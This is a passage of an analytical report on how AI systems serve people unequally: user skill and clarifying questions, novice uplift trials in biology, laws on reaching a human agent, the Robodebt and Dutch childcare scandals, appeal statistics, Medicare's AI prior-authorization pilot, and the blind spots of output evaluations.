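quality = 1 − e^(−θsx)

More effort always helps, but by less each time. If each unit of effort costs k and the user stops when more is no longer worthwhile, the quality they reach is:

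best quality = 1 − k ÷ (θs)

In an invented example, k is 0.05 and two users have skills of 0.25 and 0.5. With a model of capacity 0.4, they reach 0.50 and 0.75. With a model of capacity 0.8, they reach 0.75 and 0.875. Doubling the model's capacity halves the gap between them, from 0.25 to 0.125.

This result depends on the assumption that a model's capacity can make up for a user's lack of skill. That is reasonable if the user phrases things clumsily, since a better model can interpret clumsy phrasing, but less reasonable if the user leaves out a fact. A model with twice the capacity still can't take a missed insulin injection into account unless it asks about it.

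The image experiment fits the argument fairly well. In December 2023, 1,893 people each made at least ten attempts to reproduce a picture, some with DALL-E 2 and some with the newer DALL-E 3. DALL-E 3's pictures were closer to the target, and less skilled participants gained more from the upgrade. To find out why, the researchers ran the prompts written for the old model on the new one. This produced only 51% of the improvement, and the rest came from how people had adapted their prompts to the new model.

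Both models are now very old, but the method is still useful. A company that tests a new model only on prompts written for an older one will miss any benefit that depends on users changing how they ask, and what users lose if they don't change.

Riedl and Weidmann, by contrast, found that skill at working with AI made more difference on questions that the AI was more likely to get right. The same was not true of skill at working alone. As models improve, the advantage of people who work well with them could therefore grow. In most of the cases where working with GPT-4o turned a right answer into a wrong one, the model's advice was correct, so better advice would not prevent those errors.

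Better models therefore seem likely to narrow the gap on complete, well-defined questions, where the weakest users have most to gain. They will help less when people leave out crucial facts or can't recognise a good answer, unless developers also improve the models' follow-up questions and explanations.

### Systems that ask first

When facts are missing, the system can ask for them. Hua and colleagues repeated their test with a short instruction to ask, before giving advice, the questions most likely to change how urgent the case seemed. First replies with premature home-care advice fell from 9 of 12 to none. In 10 of 12 conversations, the models also wrote a summary for the patient to read to a clinician, compared with none before.

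A company could easily add such an instruction, but a model that follows it may still not ask the right question. In the vomiting case, even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked about chronic illness or medication in its first reply.

People seem to like an assistant that asks for details before answering. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies at Google with 163 participants in total. In a blinded comparison, participants rated such an assistant as more helpful and relevant than an ordinary one. These ratings don't measure whether the participants made better decisions.

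Being asked about their preferences can also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or a smart lock, and half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Each person saw three replies that the researchers had prepared, two of which broke a stated requirement. For example, one reply proposed installing a lock in two weeks when the user needed it within one.

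| | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct reply unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed reply unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reading the reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

The questions made people more likely to accept both correct and flawed replies, by similar amounts, so they had little effect on how well people could tell the two apart. People were more likely to accept a flaw in a part of the plan that a question had covered (60%) than in other parts (43%). They may have assumed that the assistant had dealt with that part because it had asked about it.

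Half of the participants used AI every day, and 143 of the 180 said they always or often checked details themselves. Using AI regularly and meaning to check details evidently weren't enough to protect them.

Questions can still do more good than harm if they improve the replies enough. At these acceptance rates, users will accept fewer flawed replies only if asking questions first cuts the share of replies that are flawed by at least a quarter, for example from 20% to below 15%. The experiment couldn't measure whether questions reduce flaws because it fixed the number of flaws.

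Questions also take effort to answer. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) models the choice between asking and guessing. The system asks about some of a user's yes-or-no preferences and guesses the rest. In the simplest version, the user gains one point for each preference the system gets right and loses one for each question they answer.

Suppose 100 people each want a holiday plan that involves ten choices between a museum and a café. Ninety usually prefer museums and ten usually prefer cafés, but each person wants the other option for 10% of the choices. If the system asks nothing, it does best by choosing museums for everyone. It can also ask each person about one choice and use the answer to guess the other nine.

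| Average points (invented example) | Museum-goers | Café-goers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 9.0 | 1.0 | 8.2 |
| One question | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

A company that maximises average satisfaction would not ask, and the café-goers would get a plan that hardly suits them. Asking one question lowers satisfaction by 1.6 points for each user in the majority and raises it by 6.4 for each user in the minority. Whether asking is worthwhile depends on how much the company cares about users with unusual tastes.

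Caring more about inequality doesn't always justify asking more questions, however. In some versions of the model, a company concerned only with the worst-off user should stop asking, because questions take effort and the company might still guess all of a user's remaining preferences wrong. Park and colleagues also used real data on 5,000 people's preferences for ten kinds of sushi, and assumed that each question took less effort. Four questions gave the highest average, and stronger concern about inequality raised the best number to nine and then to all ten.

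In the model, answering a question takes everyone the same effort. In practice, it would take more for someone who has to find each question with a screen reader or repeat each answer to a speech recogniser. The benefit of asking varies even more, because a wrong guess about sushi is a minor disappointment while a wrong guess about medication can be fatal. A medical assistant should therefore ask about a fact that has only a 1 in 50 chance of changing its advice from staying at home to going to hospital, while a holiday planner can safely guess at the same odds.

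Automatically rewriting a user's request saves them the extra effort, but it can't supply facts that only the user knows, and it can make the results worse. In the image experiment, some participants used DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting their prompts without their knowledge. The rewriting cut the newer model's advantage by 58%, often because GPT-4 added details that weren't in the target picture or changed what the person meant.

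### Training users

People in the image experiment also learned without a course. Most finished in under half an hour, and people at every skill level adapted to the better model. But they could compare each attempt with the target picture. A person asking about a headache gets no such feedback, and may never find out that a different question would have led to the right answer. Practice alone is therefore less likely to help with medical or legal questions.

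Teaching people what to include might work better. Riedl and Weidmann found that the same person's messages vary from one question to the next, which suggests that including the right information is a habit people could use more consistently. To test this, researchers could give half the participants in a trial like Oxford's a ten-minute lesson on what a doctor would want to know and how to compare the suggested conditions.

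In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices four hours of training in using language models before an eight-week laboratory trial. The control group received the training too, so the trial doesn't show how much the training helped. Participants with more previous experience of language models didn't benefit detectably more from having access to one, though the researchers could check this for only one task.

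### When the gap limits misuse

That trial mainly tested whether AI could help untrained people do laboratory work that might be dangerous in the wrong hands. One group had leading models from mid-2025 and the internet, and the other had only the internet. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the other group. The models had done well on biology tests, so those tests alone would have exaggerated how much help a novice could get.

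So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues combined the results for all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Poor elicitation was one obstacle, but the models also made mistakes, and laboratory work takes manual skill that a chatbot can't supply.

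The gap offers much less protection when the work is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On many of the tests, novices with AI did about as well as the models alone, or better, so they lost little of what the models could offer.

An assistant that asks patients or worried parents for missing facts could give them better help, but asking such questions could also help a malicious novice with a dangerous project. Developers can limit this risk by having the assistant ask freely about symptoms but refuse to help with dangerous laboratory work, however well or badly the user asks.

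## Reaching a person and contesting a decision

Even a chatbot that asks the right questions can't help a customer who needs something it has no permission to do, such as reversing a charge. That customer needs a person who has that permission. People whom an insurer or a benefits office has wrongly refused also need a person who can change the decision, though they may never have used the software behind it.

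### When software replaces the help desk

A company's automated agent usually starts by matching the customer's request to a category such as "late delivery" or "billing". It then finds a help page or looks up the account. Some agents can also take actions, such as issuing refunds up to a limit. If the agent can't fulfil or understand the request, it should pass the conversation to a member of staff.

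AI customer service often works well for routine requests, which it can handle faster and more cheaply than a call centre, as PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) notes. But suppose a shop has charged someone twice for a $180 coat and its AI agent can refund at most $50. The agent may interpret the complaint correctly but only be able to explain the refund policy. If the shop hasn't given it a way to pass the case on, the customer rewords the complaint and gets the same explanation again. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee calls this "chatbot purgatory" and considers it especially harmful when people need help with debts, legal rights or health care.

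Chatbots seem to handle billing disputes particularly badly. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) cites a 2023 survey by the research firm Gartner in which chatbot users resolved 58% of returns and cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes. Today's AI agents understand language much better, but that won't help with a billing dispute if the company doesn't let them reverse the charge.

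Companies can miss the problem because of how they measure success. Many track containment, the share of conversations that never reach an employee. Brinsa points out that containment counts a customer who gives up the same as one who got an answer. An invented example shows what happens when a company makes the option to speak to a person harder to find.

| Of 1,000 conversations (invented numbers) | Option easy to find | Option hidden |
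|---|---|---|
| Software solves the problem | 450 | 450 |
| Staff take over | 300 | 150 |
| Customer gives up | 250 | 400 |
| Containment | 70% | 85% |

Containment rises by 15 points, although the software solves no more problems than before. A manager who saw only the last row would think the change had worked.

Counting repeat contacts would reveal some of the customers who gave up. If 100 of the 400 try again within three days, the company can identify them, but the other 300 still look satisfied. Asking a random sample of customers whether they got what they needed would be better, though some of the most frustrated probably wouldn't reply.

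Reaching a person doesn't always help either. Brinsa describes an employee who listens to the complaint but can't reverse the charge or contact anyone who can. Some people only need to leave a message. One anonymous New Yorker had to shout at a pharmacy's phone system for more than four minutes to leave information that staff had requested for a prescription, when a voicemail inbox would have been enough.

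### New rights to a human agent

From 1 January 2027, businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue must let Californian customers ask for a human agent during regular business hours. The law (CalMatters, *AB 1609*, 2026) requires the business to make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or book a call for a specific time within one business day. Once an agent answers, the business must also try to limit each hold to 15 minutes and the total wait to an hour. It can't present a chatbot as a human.

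The right has several weaknesses. A company can show good faith just by using "commercially reasonable" standards designed to comply with the law. Customers can't sue under the law, so they depend on public prosecutors, who can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The law doesn't cover free services, and it exempts credit reporting agencies and hospitals' communications about care and billing. A commenter on Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026) predicted that companies would book a call for the next day and then claim that the customer hadn't picked up.

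The law also doesn't require the agent to have any power to fix the problem. California's narrower food delivery law is stronger in this respect. Since January 2026, it has required delivery platforms to provide full refunds to the original payment method and human help when automation fails, according to Contact Center Pipeline's *Automation, Refunds, and Rights to a Human*.

New York City proposed its own rule in October 2026. Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, reports that the rule would apply to any company doing business in the city and to any system in which technology does all or substantially all of the communicating, including old telephone menus. Companies would have to disclose the automation and avoid repeatedly sending people to menus or answers that don't address their problem.

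According to Brinsa's account of the draft, the city would presume that a business with no route to a person was breaking the rule, though the business could try to prove otherwise. A single step, such as pressing 0, should put the customer in a queue and give an estimated wait. If nobody is free or the queue is unreasonably long, the business could offer an alternative such as email or a callback. Unlike California, the city sets no 15-minute target.

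Violators would pay fines of $525, $1,050 and then $3,500, and owe restitution to the customers they harmed. For a large company, restitution could matter far more than the fines. Businesses would also have to count repeat contacts within 72 hours. The city scheduled a hearing for 19 November. Companies would get a transition period after the rule takes effect.

Businesses opposed California's bill mainly because of its cost and its effect on the quality of service. The California Chamber of Commerce's *CalChamber Led Coalition Letter on CA AB 1609* (2026) objected to an earlier draft that limited each hold to five minutes and total hold time to ten. It warned that companies would have to hire large numbers of staff, and that agents watching the clock would make mistakes. For example, when a caller claims to be the executor of a dead customer's pension, the agent has to check the death, the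 caller's identity and their legal authority, and rushing those checks would make fraud easier.

Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) added that the draft did not account for ordinary swings in demand. This is a good objection to a short deadline. Suppose a company has 20 agents who each handle six calls an hour, and 180 customers ask for a person during the busiest hour. At the end of that hour, 60 are still waiting, and the last of them will wait another 30 minutes. The company would need 28 agents to keep that wait under five minutes, or 24 to keep it to 15. If it can book calls for later in the day, the original 20 may be enough.

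The final law addresses much of the criticism by allowing booked calls and longer holds. It also doesn't require companies to open a phone line if they have never had one. Large businesses must now offer a human agent whether or not they use a chatbot, so dropping a chatbot wouldn't free them from this duty. This addresses another objection, that companies would drop useful chatbots to avoid providing human support.

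Booked calls may also suit customers better than a 15-minute queue. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) cites one company's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. Only 16% of that group, or about 13% of everyone surveyed, would wait 11 minutes or more.

### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

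A person who depends on a government benefit can't go elsewhere, as a dissatisfied customer sometimes can. Two scandals show how badly a wrong decision can hurt people who have no practical way to challenge it.

Australia's Robodebt scheme claimed welfare debts from people between 2015 and 2019. Their benefits depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a figure for the year. If someone didn't supply payslips, the system could divide the annual figure by 26 and assume they had earned the same amount every fortnight.

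To see why this fails, suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A woman earns A$1,600 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly receives A$500 a fortnight for the other half. Averaging gives her an income of A$800 in every fortnight, which would entitle her to only A$150. The system calculates that she was overpaid by A$350 in each of the 13 fortnights she was out of work and bills her A$4,550, although she owes nothing.

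Dividing by 26 isn't AI, but automation let the government send such claims in huge numbers, with far less checking by staff than before. In 2021 a Federal Court judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model trained on earlier cases to score claims for childcare benefit, and officials examined those with high scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Fraud investigators also picked out families in other ways, such as by the childcare agency they used.

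Officials then decided what parents owed, and often demanded a whole year's benefit back because of a small mistake. A parent who received €10,000 but couldn't prove €100 of their own contribution to the childcare costs might have to repay the full €10,000. The model affected who came under suspicion, but the harsh repayments came from how officials and judges interpreted the law. The affair ruined tens of thousands of families financially, and the Dutch government resigned over it in January 2021.

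### What it takes to contest a decision

To get a wrong decision corrected, a person has to learn of it, get reasons they can answer, find a usable way to challenge it, reach a reviewer with enough authority to correct it, and receive the remedy in time. Both scandals went wrong at every step. If 80% of the people who reach each step get past it, only about 33% get through all five.

Some Australians first heard of their debt from a debt collector because earlier letters had gone to old addresses. The Dutch tax authority kept a list of suspected fraudsters without telling the people on it. Job applicants often know they were rejected but not whether software contributed to the decision, as in the dispute over Intuit's use of HireVue.

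A useful reason for a decision is specific enough to disprove. If the letter to the woman in the example had stated that she earned A$800 in the first two weeks of March, she could have sent a bank statement showing that she earned nothing. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman found in 2017 that Robodebt's early letters didn't properly explain how averaging worked. Dutch parents who asked for their files received pages with much of the text blacked out. According to a 2021 investigation by Amnesty International, even the officials who reviewed high-risk claims got no information about why the model had given those claims a high score.

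People also need a way to contest decisions that they can manage in practice. Robodebt in effect required people to prove that they didn't owe the money, often with payslips several years old from employers that might have closed. Its early letters left out the number of the dedicated helpline. In the Netherlands, the tax authority stopped some parents' benefits and then took far longer than the law allowed to answer their objections. Parents who can't afford childcare may not be able to keep working while they wait.

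A reviewer's authority can be too narrow. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled several times that averaging didn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal against his rulings, but it kept using the method, and Robodebt continued for more than two years. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so most other people with the same kind of debt had no way of knowing about his rulings.

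Dutch parents could appeal to the country's highest administrative court, which had the authority to rule in their favor, but until October 2019 it held that the law required full repayment. An appeal does little for someone if the reviewer accepts a bad rule, though it can help when a rule has been misapplied.

Money that arrives years later can't fully repair the damage. Australia began large-scale refunds in 2020 and in 2025 agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. The Netherlands offered affected parents at least €30,000 each, but many waited years for a full assessment of their losses, and some had lost their homes by then.

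### The arithmetic of appeals

An appeals process can leave most mistakes uncorrected when few people appeal, though organisations often cite theirs as evidence that they correct their mistakes. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 1,000 requests. If 10% of the people appeal and 80% of those 100 appeals succeed, the insurer reverses 80 refusals and leaves the other 920 in place.

Better reviewers would barely change this, because 900 wrong refusals would stand even if every appeal succeeded. Doubling the share of people who appeal would leave 840, even with the same reviewers. Making it easier to appeal would therefore help much more here than improving how appeals are reviewed.

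The invented rates are close to real ones. In Medicare Advantage, the US government pays private health plans to cover people, mostly those over 65. These plans often require prior authorization, meaning a doctor must get the insurer's approval before providing a treatment. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, by the health policy research organisation KFF, found that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7%. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, up from 7.5% in 2019. Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials.

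That comes to about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, so about 3.6 million denials went unchallenged. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, a persistent doctor or a lot to lose, so the share of unchallenged denials that were wrong may differ from the roughly 80% reversed on appeal.

Two insurers can have the same appeal figures but very different error rates. Suppose each denies 10,000 requests and receives 1,150 appeals. For simplicity, assume the reviewers are always right.

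| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Appeals against wrong denials | 928 | 928 |
| Appeals against correct denials | 222 | 222 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 81% | 81% |
| Share of all denials that were wrong | 10% | 80% |

We can't tell from the success rate among appeals whether an insurer is like A, where nearly everyone with a good case appeals, or like B, where 7,072 people with a good case don't. If every reversal in the 2024 data corrected a wrong denial and every failed appeal was rightly rejected, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from about 9% to 98%.

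Even a successful appeal doesn't prove that the first decision was unreasonable, because the doctor may have left out a document and supplied it later. The patient still went without treatment in the meantime. Independent clinicians could estimate the error rate by reviewing a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed. If they found 120 mistakes among 400 cases, the estimate would be 30%, give or take about 4.5 points.

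More recent figures come from a different source, so they can't be compared with the earlier ones to show a trend. A 2024 federal rule made insurers publish their own results, and KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* summarises the results for 2025. It covers 14 insurers with about 71 million members, according to MedCity News' *KFF* (2026).

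| Type of plan, 2025 | Standard requests denied | Denials reversed on appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care (people on low incomes) | 14% | 47% |
| Affordable Care Act marketplace | 18% | 43% |

Neither set of figures shows how many denials involved AI. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* notes that several large insurers have faced congressional investigations and patient lawsuits over algorithms that allegedly led to improper denials, often without human oversight.

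### Medicare's AI pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required prior authorization. That changed in six states in January 2026, when the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) began a pilot called WISeR. Private companies use AI to help review requests for certain services that CMS considers prone to waste. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* lists the states as New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington, and gives an end date of December 2031.

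Early results suggest a high denial rate. Records obtained by the digital rights group EFF show that two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, denied more requests than it approved, and CMS required it to submit an improvement plan. In Medicare Advantage, by comparison, insurers fully or partly approved more than 92% of requests in 2024.

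In PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, the CMS official responsible for the pilot predicted some initial variation from Medicare Advantage. The chief medical officer of Cohere Health, which makes prior authorization software, expected approvals to rise as doctors learned what documents to send. That is plausible, and later figures could confirm it. But a request that fails for lack of paperwork still delays care. The *Snapshot Report* from Senator Cantwell's office, which draws on data from 16 hospitals in Washington State, reports longer waits. The senator opposes the pilot, and hospitals have a financial interest in approvals.

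The companies have an incentive to refuse, because CMS pays them a share of the spending they prevent. EFF found that a low quality score reduces their payment by only 5% to 10%. For example, if a company would earn $1 million from careful reviews and $1.2 million from excessively strict ones, it would still earn $1.08 million from the strict reviews after a 10% penalty.

Appealing is also unusually difficult. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that a provider can appeal only after performing the service and submitting a claim. Providers can resubmit a refused request with more evidence, which may be enough if the problem was paperwork. But if the company keeps refusing, someone has to risk paying for the treatment before the provider can appeal. A hospital might take that risk for a cheap procedure, but many patients couldn't for an expensive one, and those who go without treatment aren't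 counted in the appeal figures.

### The law on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person get human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must also contain suitable safeguards.

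The word "solely" leaves a large gap, because an organisation can avoid the restriction by having an employee take part in the decision. The EU's highest court narrowed this gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that automatically producing a credit score can itself be a decision under Article 22 if a lender relies heavily on the score. In 2025 the court ruled that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system used their data, and that handing over a formula isn't enough.

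Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers more of the decisions that humans make with AI. If a high-risk AI system contributed to a decision that significantly harmed someone, the article gives that person a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits. The article doesn't by itself give anyone a right to have the decision changed.

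Neither article would clearly have covered both scandals, even if both had happened in the EU under today's rules. Robodebt's averaging probably wouldn't count as AI under the AI Act, because people wrote the whole rule, but Article 22 applies to any automated processing. In the Dutch affair, Article 22 might not have applied because officials made the final decisions, but Article 86 would have entitled parents to an explanation of the risk model's role in those decisions.

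The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act, has made the timing of Article 86 less certain. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, with the first now starting in December 2027. Article 86 had its own start date of August 2026, but it applies only if a system counts as high-risk, so someone who relied on it today might not succeed. The amendment did not change the GDPR. In November 2025, the European Commission separately proposed letting companies use the contract exception in the GDPR's Article 22 even where a human could have made the decision.

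The UK has gone further in allowing automation with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act lifts the general restriction on automating significant decisions in most cases, but keeps tight limits for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must still tell people about the decision and let them respond, get a human to intervene and contest it. Protection now depends more on people using these rights, and the Medicare figures suggest that most people won't use them.

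The United States relies more on rules for particular states and industries. Minnesota's privacy law lets people question the result of certain automated profiling, learn the reason for it and find out what they could have done to get a different result. Since 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting AI alone deny care as medically unnecessary, so a qualified clinician has to decide. From January 2027, California's privacy rules will also let people opt out of some automated decisions, including those about loans, housing and jobs. A business can refuse the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who has the authority to overturn the decision.

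### Whether human reviewers merely confirm the machine

Most of these laws rely on a human reviewer to catch the machine's mistakes. But the reviewer may approve whatever the machine recommends, and the review would then add delay and expense while making the decision look fairer than it is.

There is good evidence that this happens. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used a system to reject more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too short to read a medical file. The system compared diagnoses with a list of approved tests, so it didn't need AI. Cigna replied that it used the system to speed up payment for common, inexpensive tests that patients had already had.

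Reviewers can struggle even when they have time. Doctors who used a language model became more accurate overall but often followed its mistakes, as the previous section described. The Dutch officials had even less information because they knew a claim's risk score but not the reason for it.

But reviewers often change the result on appeal. Medicare Advantage insurers reversed four in five of the denials that people challenged in 2024, and Carney rejected Robodebt's averaging. A person who appeals can provide new evidence and explain what went wrong, while an employee who approves a long list of automated refusals usually has only the information the machine used. So the objection is much more convincing against routine sign-off than against a proper appeal.

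Organisations could test their reviewers by secretly adding cases with known answers. Suppose a company puts 100 wrong refusals and 100 correct ones into the queue. If reviewers reverse 15 of the wrong ones and 5 of the correct ones, they are adding very little. If they reverse 80 and 5, the review is worthwhile. Without the correct refusals in the test, a reviewer who reversed every refusal would get a perfect score. Organisations could also have reviewers record their own decision before they see the machine's, which would make it harder for them simply to agree with it.

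Careful review may be cheaper than it seems. Spending 20 minutes on each of Medicare Advantage's 4.1 million denials in 2024 would have taken about 1.4 million hours, a year's work for about 760 full-time reviewers. That expense is substantial, but small for an industry that covers tens of millions of people. An insurer that couldn't afford it could automate approvals, which patients have no reason to contest, and have its clinicians concentrate on refusals.

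### Appeals against closed AI accounts

AI companies also make decisions about their own users. They close the accounts of users who appear to break their rules, for example by using a model for fraud or by being under the minimum age. The user may lose access to the model, saved conversations and time they have paid for, and a developer may lose a product that depends on the model.

Even an accurate detector can close many innocent users' accounts, because most users do nothing wrong. Suppose 1% of a million users are abusive. The detector catches 90% of them, or 9,000 people, and wrongly flags only 0.2% of everyone else, which is 1,980 people. About 18% of the closed accounts belong to innocent users.

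Now suppose that half of the innocent users appeal, along with 80% of the abusive ones, who have nothing to lose by trying. If the reviewers make no mistakes, they restore 990 accounts from 8,190 appeals, or 12%. The company might conclude that it rarely makes mistakes, although its true error rate is 18% and another 990 innocent users remain locked out.

OpenAI and Anthropic both let users appeal through an online form. A company has a legitimate reason to keep its explanation short, since telling a fraudster exactly how they were caught would help them avoid detection. But an innocent user can't answer an accusation as vague as "suspicious activity". Telling users which rule they are accused of breaking, and roughly when, would often let them respond without revealing how the detector works.

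The new customer service rights may not help much. California's law excludes services, or parts of services, that offer a free option, and it isn't clear whether this excludes paying subscribers to a chatbot that also has a free version. Even an agent who answered within 15 minutes might have no power to restore the account.

Article 22 may help people who depend on an account for their living. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court ruled against Uber in a case brought by drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated over alleged fraud. The court found that human involvement in most of the decisions was little more than symbolic, so they counted as automated. A developer in the EU who lost their income because an account was deactivated this way could make a similar argument, but someone who used a chatbot for recipes probably couldn't show that losing access affected them significantly enough.

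Companies could reduce the harm without weakening their defences against abuse. While an appeal is pending, they could refund unused subscription time and let people download their conversations, unless the data is dangerous. People should be able to use the appeal form without logging in, and with a screen reader. For less serious violations, a company could limit the account until a person has reviewed it, so that an innocent user doesn't lose all access because of one mistaken flag.

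## What output evaluations measure and what they miss

AI companies rely heavily on output evaluations when they decide whether a model is ready for release. Such a test has a fixed set of prompts, the model's reply to each one, a scorer (a person, an answer key or another model) and an average. With n prompts:

score = (score of reply 1 + score of reply 2 + … + score of reply n) ÷ n

Suppose a company tests a health chatbot on 200 questions and it answers 180 correctly, a score of 90%. The company then adds a puzzle to its sign-in page that blind people can't solve. The score stays at 90%, because the tester sends the questions straight to the model without signing in. It would stay at 90% even if the company locked out every customer. The score is calculated only from the model's answers, so it doesn't depend on how many people can use the chatbot.

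Improving the model doesn't reveal the lockout either. If the next version answers 196 questions correctly, the score rises to 98%, but the blind customers still get no answers. Safety tests often measure the share of replies that break no rule, which also stays the same no matter how many people the company turns away.

Because the test doesn't involve people, other researchers can repeat it, and a developer can compare two versions of a model on the same questions within hours. But the 90% doesn't measure the share of people whom the chatbot helps.

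### Usage logs have the same flaw

Records of real customers cover only the people who managed to start using the system. Suppose 1,000 people want to use a chatbot. Some barrier stops 300 of them before their first message, and 630 of the other 700 get what they need. The log shows a success rate of 90%, but only 63% of everyone who wanted help from the chatbot got it.

The log can also move in the wrong direction when the company changes something.

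| Invented example, 1,000 people | Get in | Succeed | Success rate in the log | Success rate among all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 700 | 630 | 90% | 63% |
| A repair lets in 200 more, of whom 140 succeed | 900 | 770 | 86% | 77% |
| Instead, a new check stops 100 of the original 700, half of whom had been succeeding | 600 | 580 | 97% | 58% |

The repair helps 140 more people but lowers the rate in the log, because the new users have more trouble than the existing ones. The new check raises the rate even though it takes help away from 50 people. A manager who judged both changes by the log would undo the repair and keep the check.

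To get the true rate, the company has to multiply the rate in the log by the share of people who get in, which the log doesn't record. The same 630 successes could come from 10,000 people who wanted help, which would make the true rate 6.3%. Recording failed sign-ins and abandoned pages lets the company count some of the missing people. If it recorded 120 of the 300 this way, it would calculate 630 out of 820, or 77%, which is closer but still 14 points too high.

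Customer surveys can go wrong in the same way. *Phone-only support leaves some disabled people out* (Steenhout, 2026) describes a client who concluded from an exit survey that phone support was better for its customers. Customers who couldn't use the phone never reached the survey. Some callers might also have been unable to answer it, because a phone survey can require them to press a number before the prompt times out, and an online survey can begin with a CAPTCHA.

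Other call statistics can mislead too. When callers hang up because the agent can't understand them, the average call gets shorter, which looks like efficiency. Some disabled customers ask another person to call for them, and the company may never know they couldn't make the call themselves. Steenhout doesn't name the client or give any figures, so the case illustrates the mistake but doesn't show how common it is.

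Replacing the phone with email would exclude different people, since some people with dyslexia or limited use of their hands find speaking easier than writing. Steenhout recommends keeping the phone, adding a written alternative and looking for the people who gave up. A company can count calls that end before anyone answers, put a feedback link beside the phone number and ask disability organisations to pass the link on. These steps would find more of these customers, though those who have stopped trying are still the hardest to count.

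### When test prompts come from the log

Output evaluations can inherit this flaw because developers now take many of their prompts from real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, describes tests based on difficult conversations from the company's products. To test factual accuracy, OpenAI took conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a mistake and checked whether the new model repeated that mistake or made any others.

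Real conversations are probably better test material than questions a researcher makes up, but they come only from people who could access the system and send a message. Flagged conversations come only from people who also noticed a mistake and reported it. A blind person who can't compare an AI description with the label on a medicine tube is much less likely to flag an error in the description.

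Suppose a model makes 1,000 mistakes, half in replies to people who can check the answer and half in replies to people who can't. If the first group reports 10% of the mistakes it receives and the second reports 1%, the developer gets 50 reports from the first group and 5 from the second. If the developer builds a test from these reports, about 91% of it will come from people who could check the answer. A model could improve greatly on this test while making as many mistakes as before for the people who can't check its answers and most need them to be right.

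### What surveys of evaluations found

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) argues for testing more than outputs and divides evaluation into three layers. The capability layer covers a system's outputs and components. The human interaction layer covers what happens when people use the system, including whether it does its job for them and which groups it works well for. The systemic impact layer covers effects on society, the economy and the environment, such as how widely people in different countries adopt AI tools.

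The argument comes from safety engineering. Engineers once tested each part of a system separately and added up the results, which worked reasonably well for hazardous materials in tightly controlled processes. It works badly when people and software interact freely, because an accident can happen even when every part does what its designers intended. Similarly, the programmer's AI assistant produced an answer and the screen displayed it, but the screen reader skipped it.

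Weidinger and colleagues collected the safety evaluations they knew of up to October 2023 and found few at the human interaction and systemic layers. Three quarters of the evaluations tested text output. Of 83 evaluations of stereotypes and toxic content, 60 covered only text. Several bias tests were limited to binary gender or skin colour and left out disability, age, nationality and social class.

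Their survey didn't separate evaluations by type of input, so it can't show how many tested whether a system understood speech. It is also three years old and predates many studies of how people use AI, including the Oxford trial.

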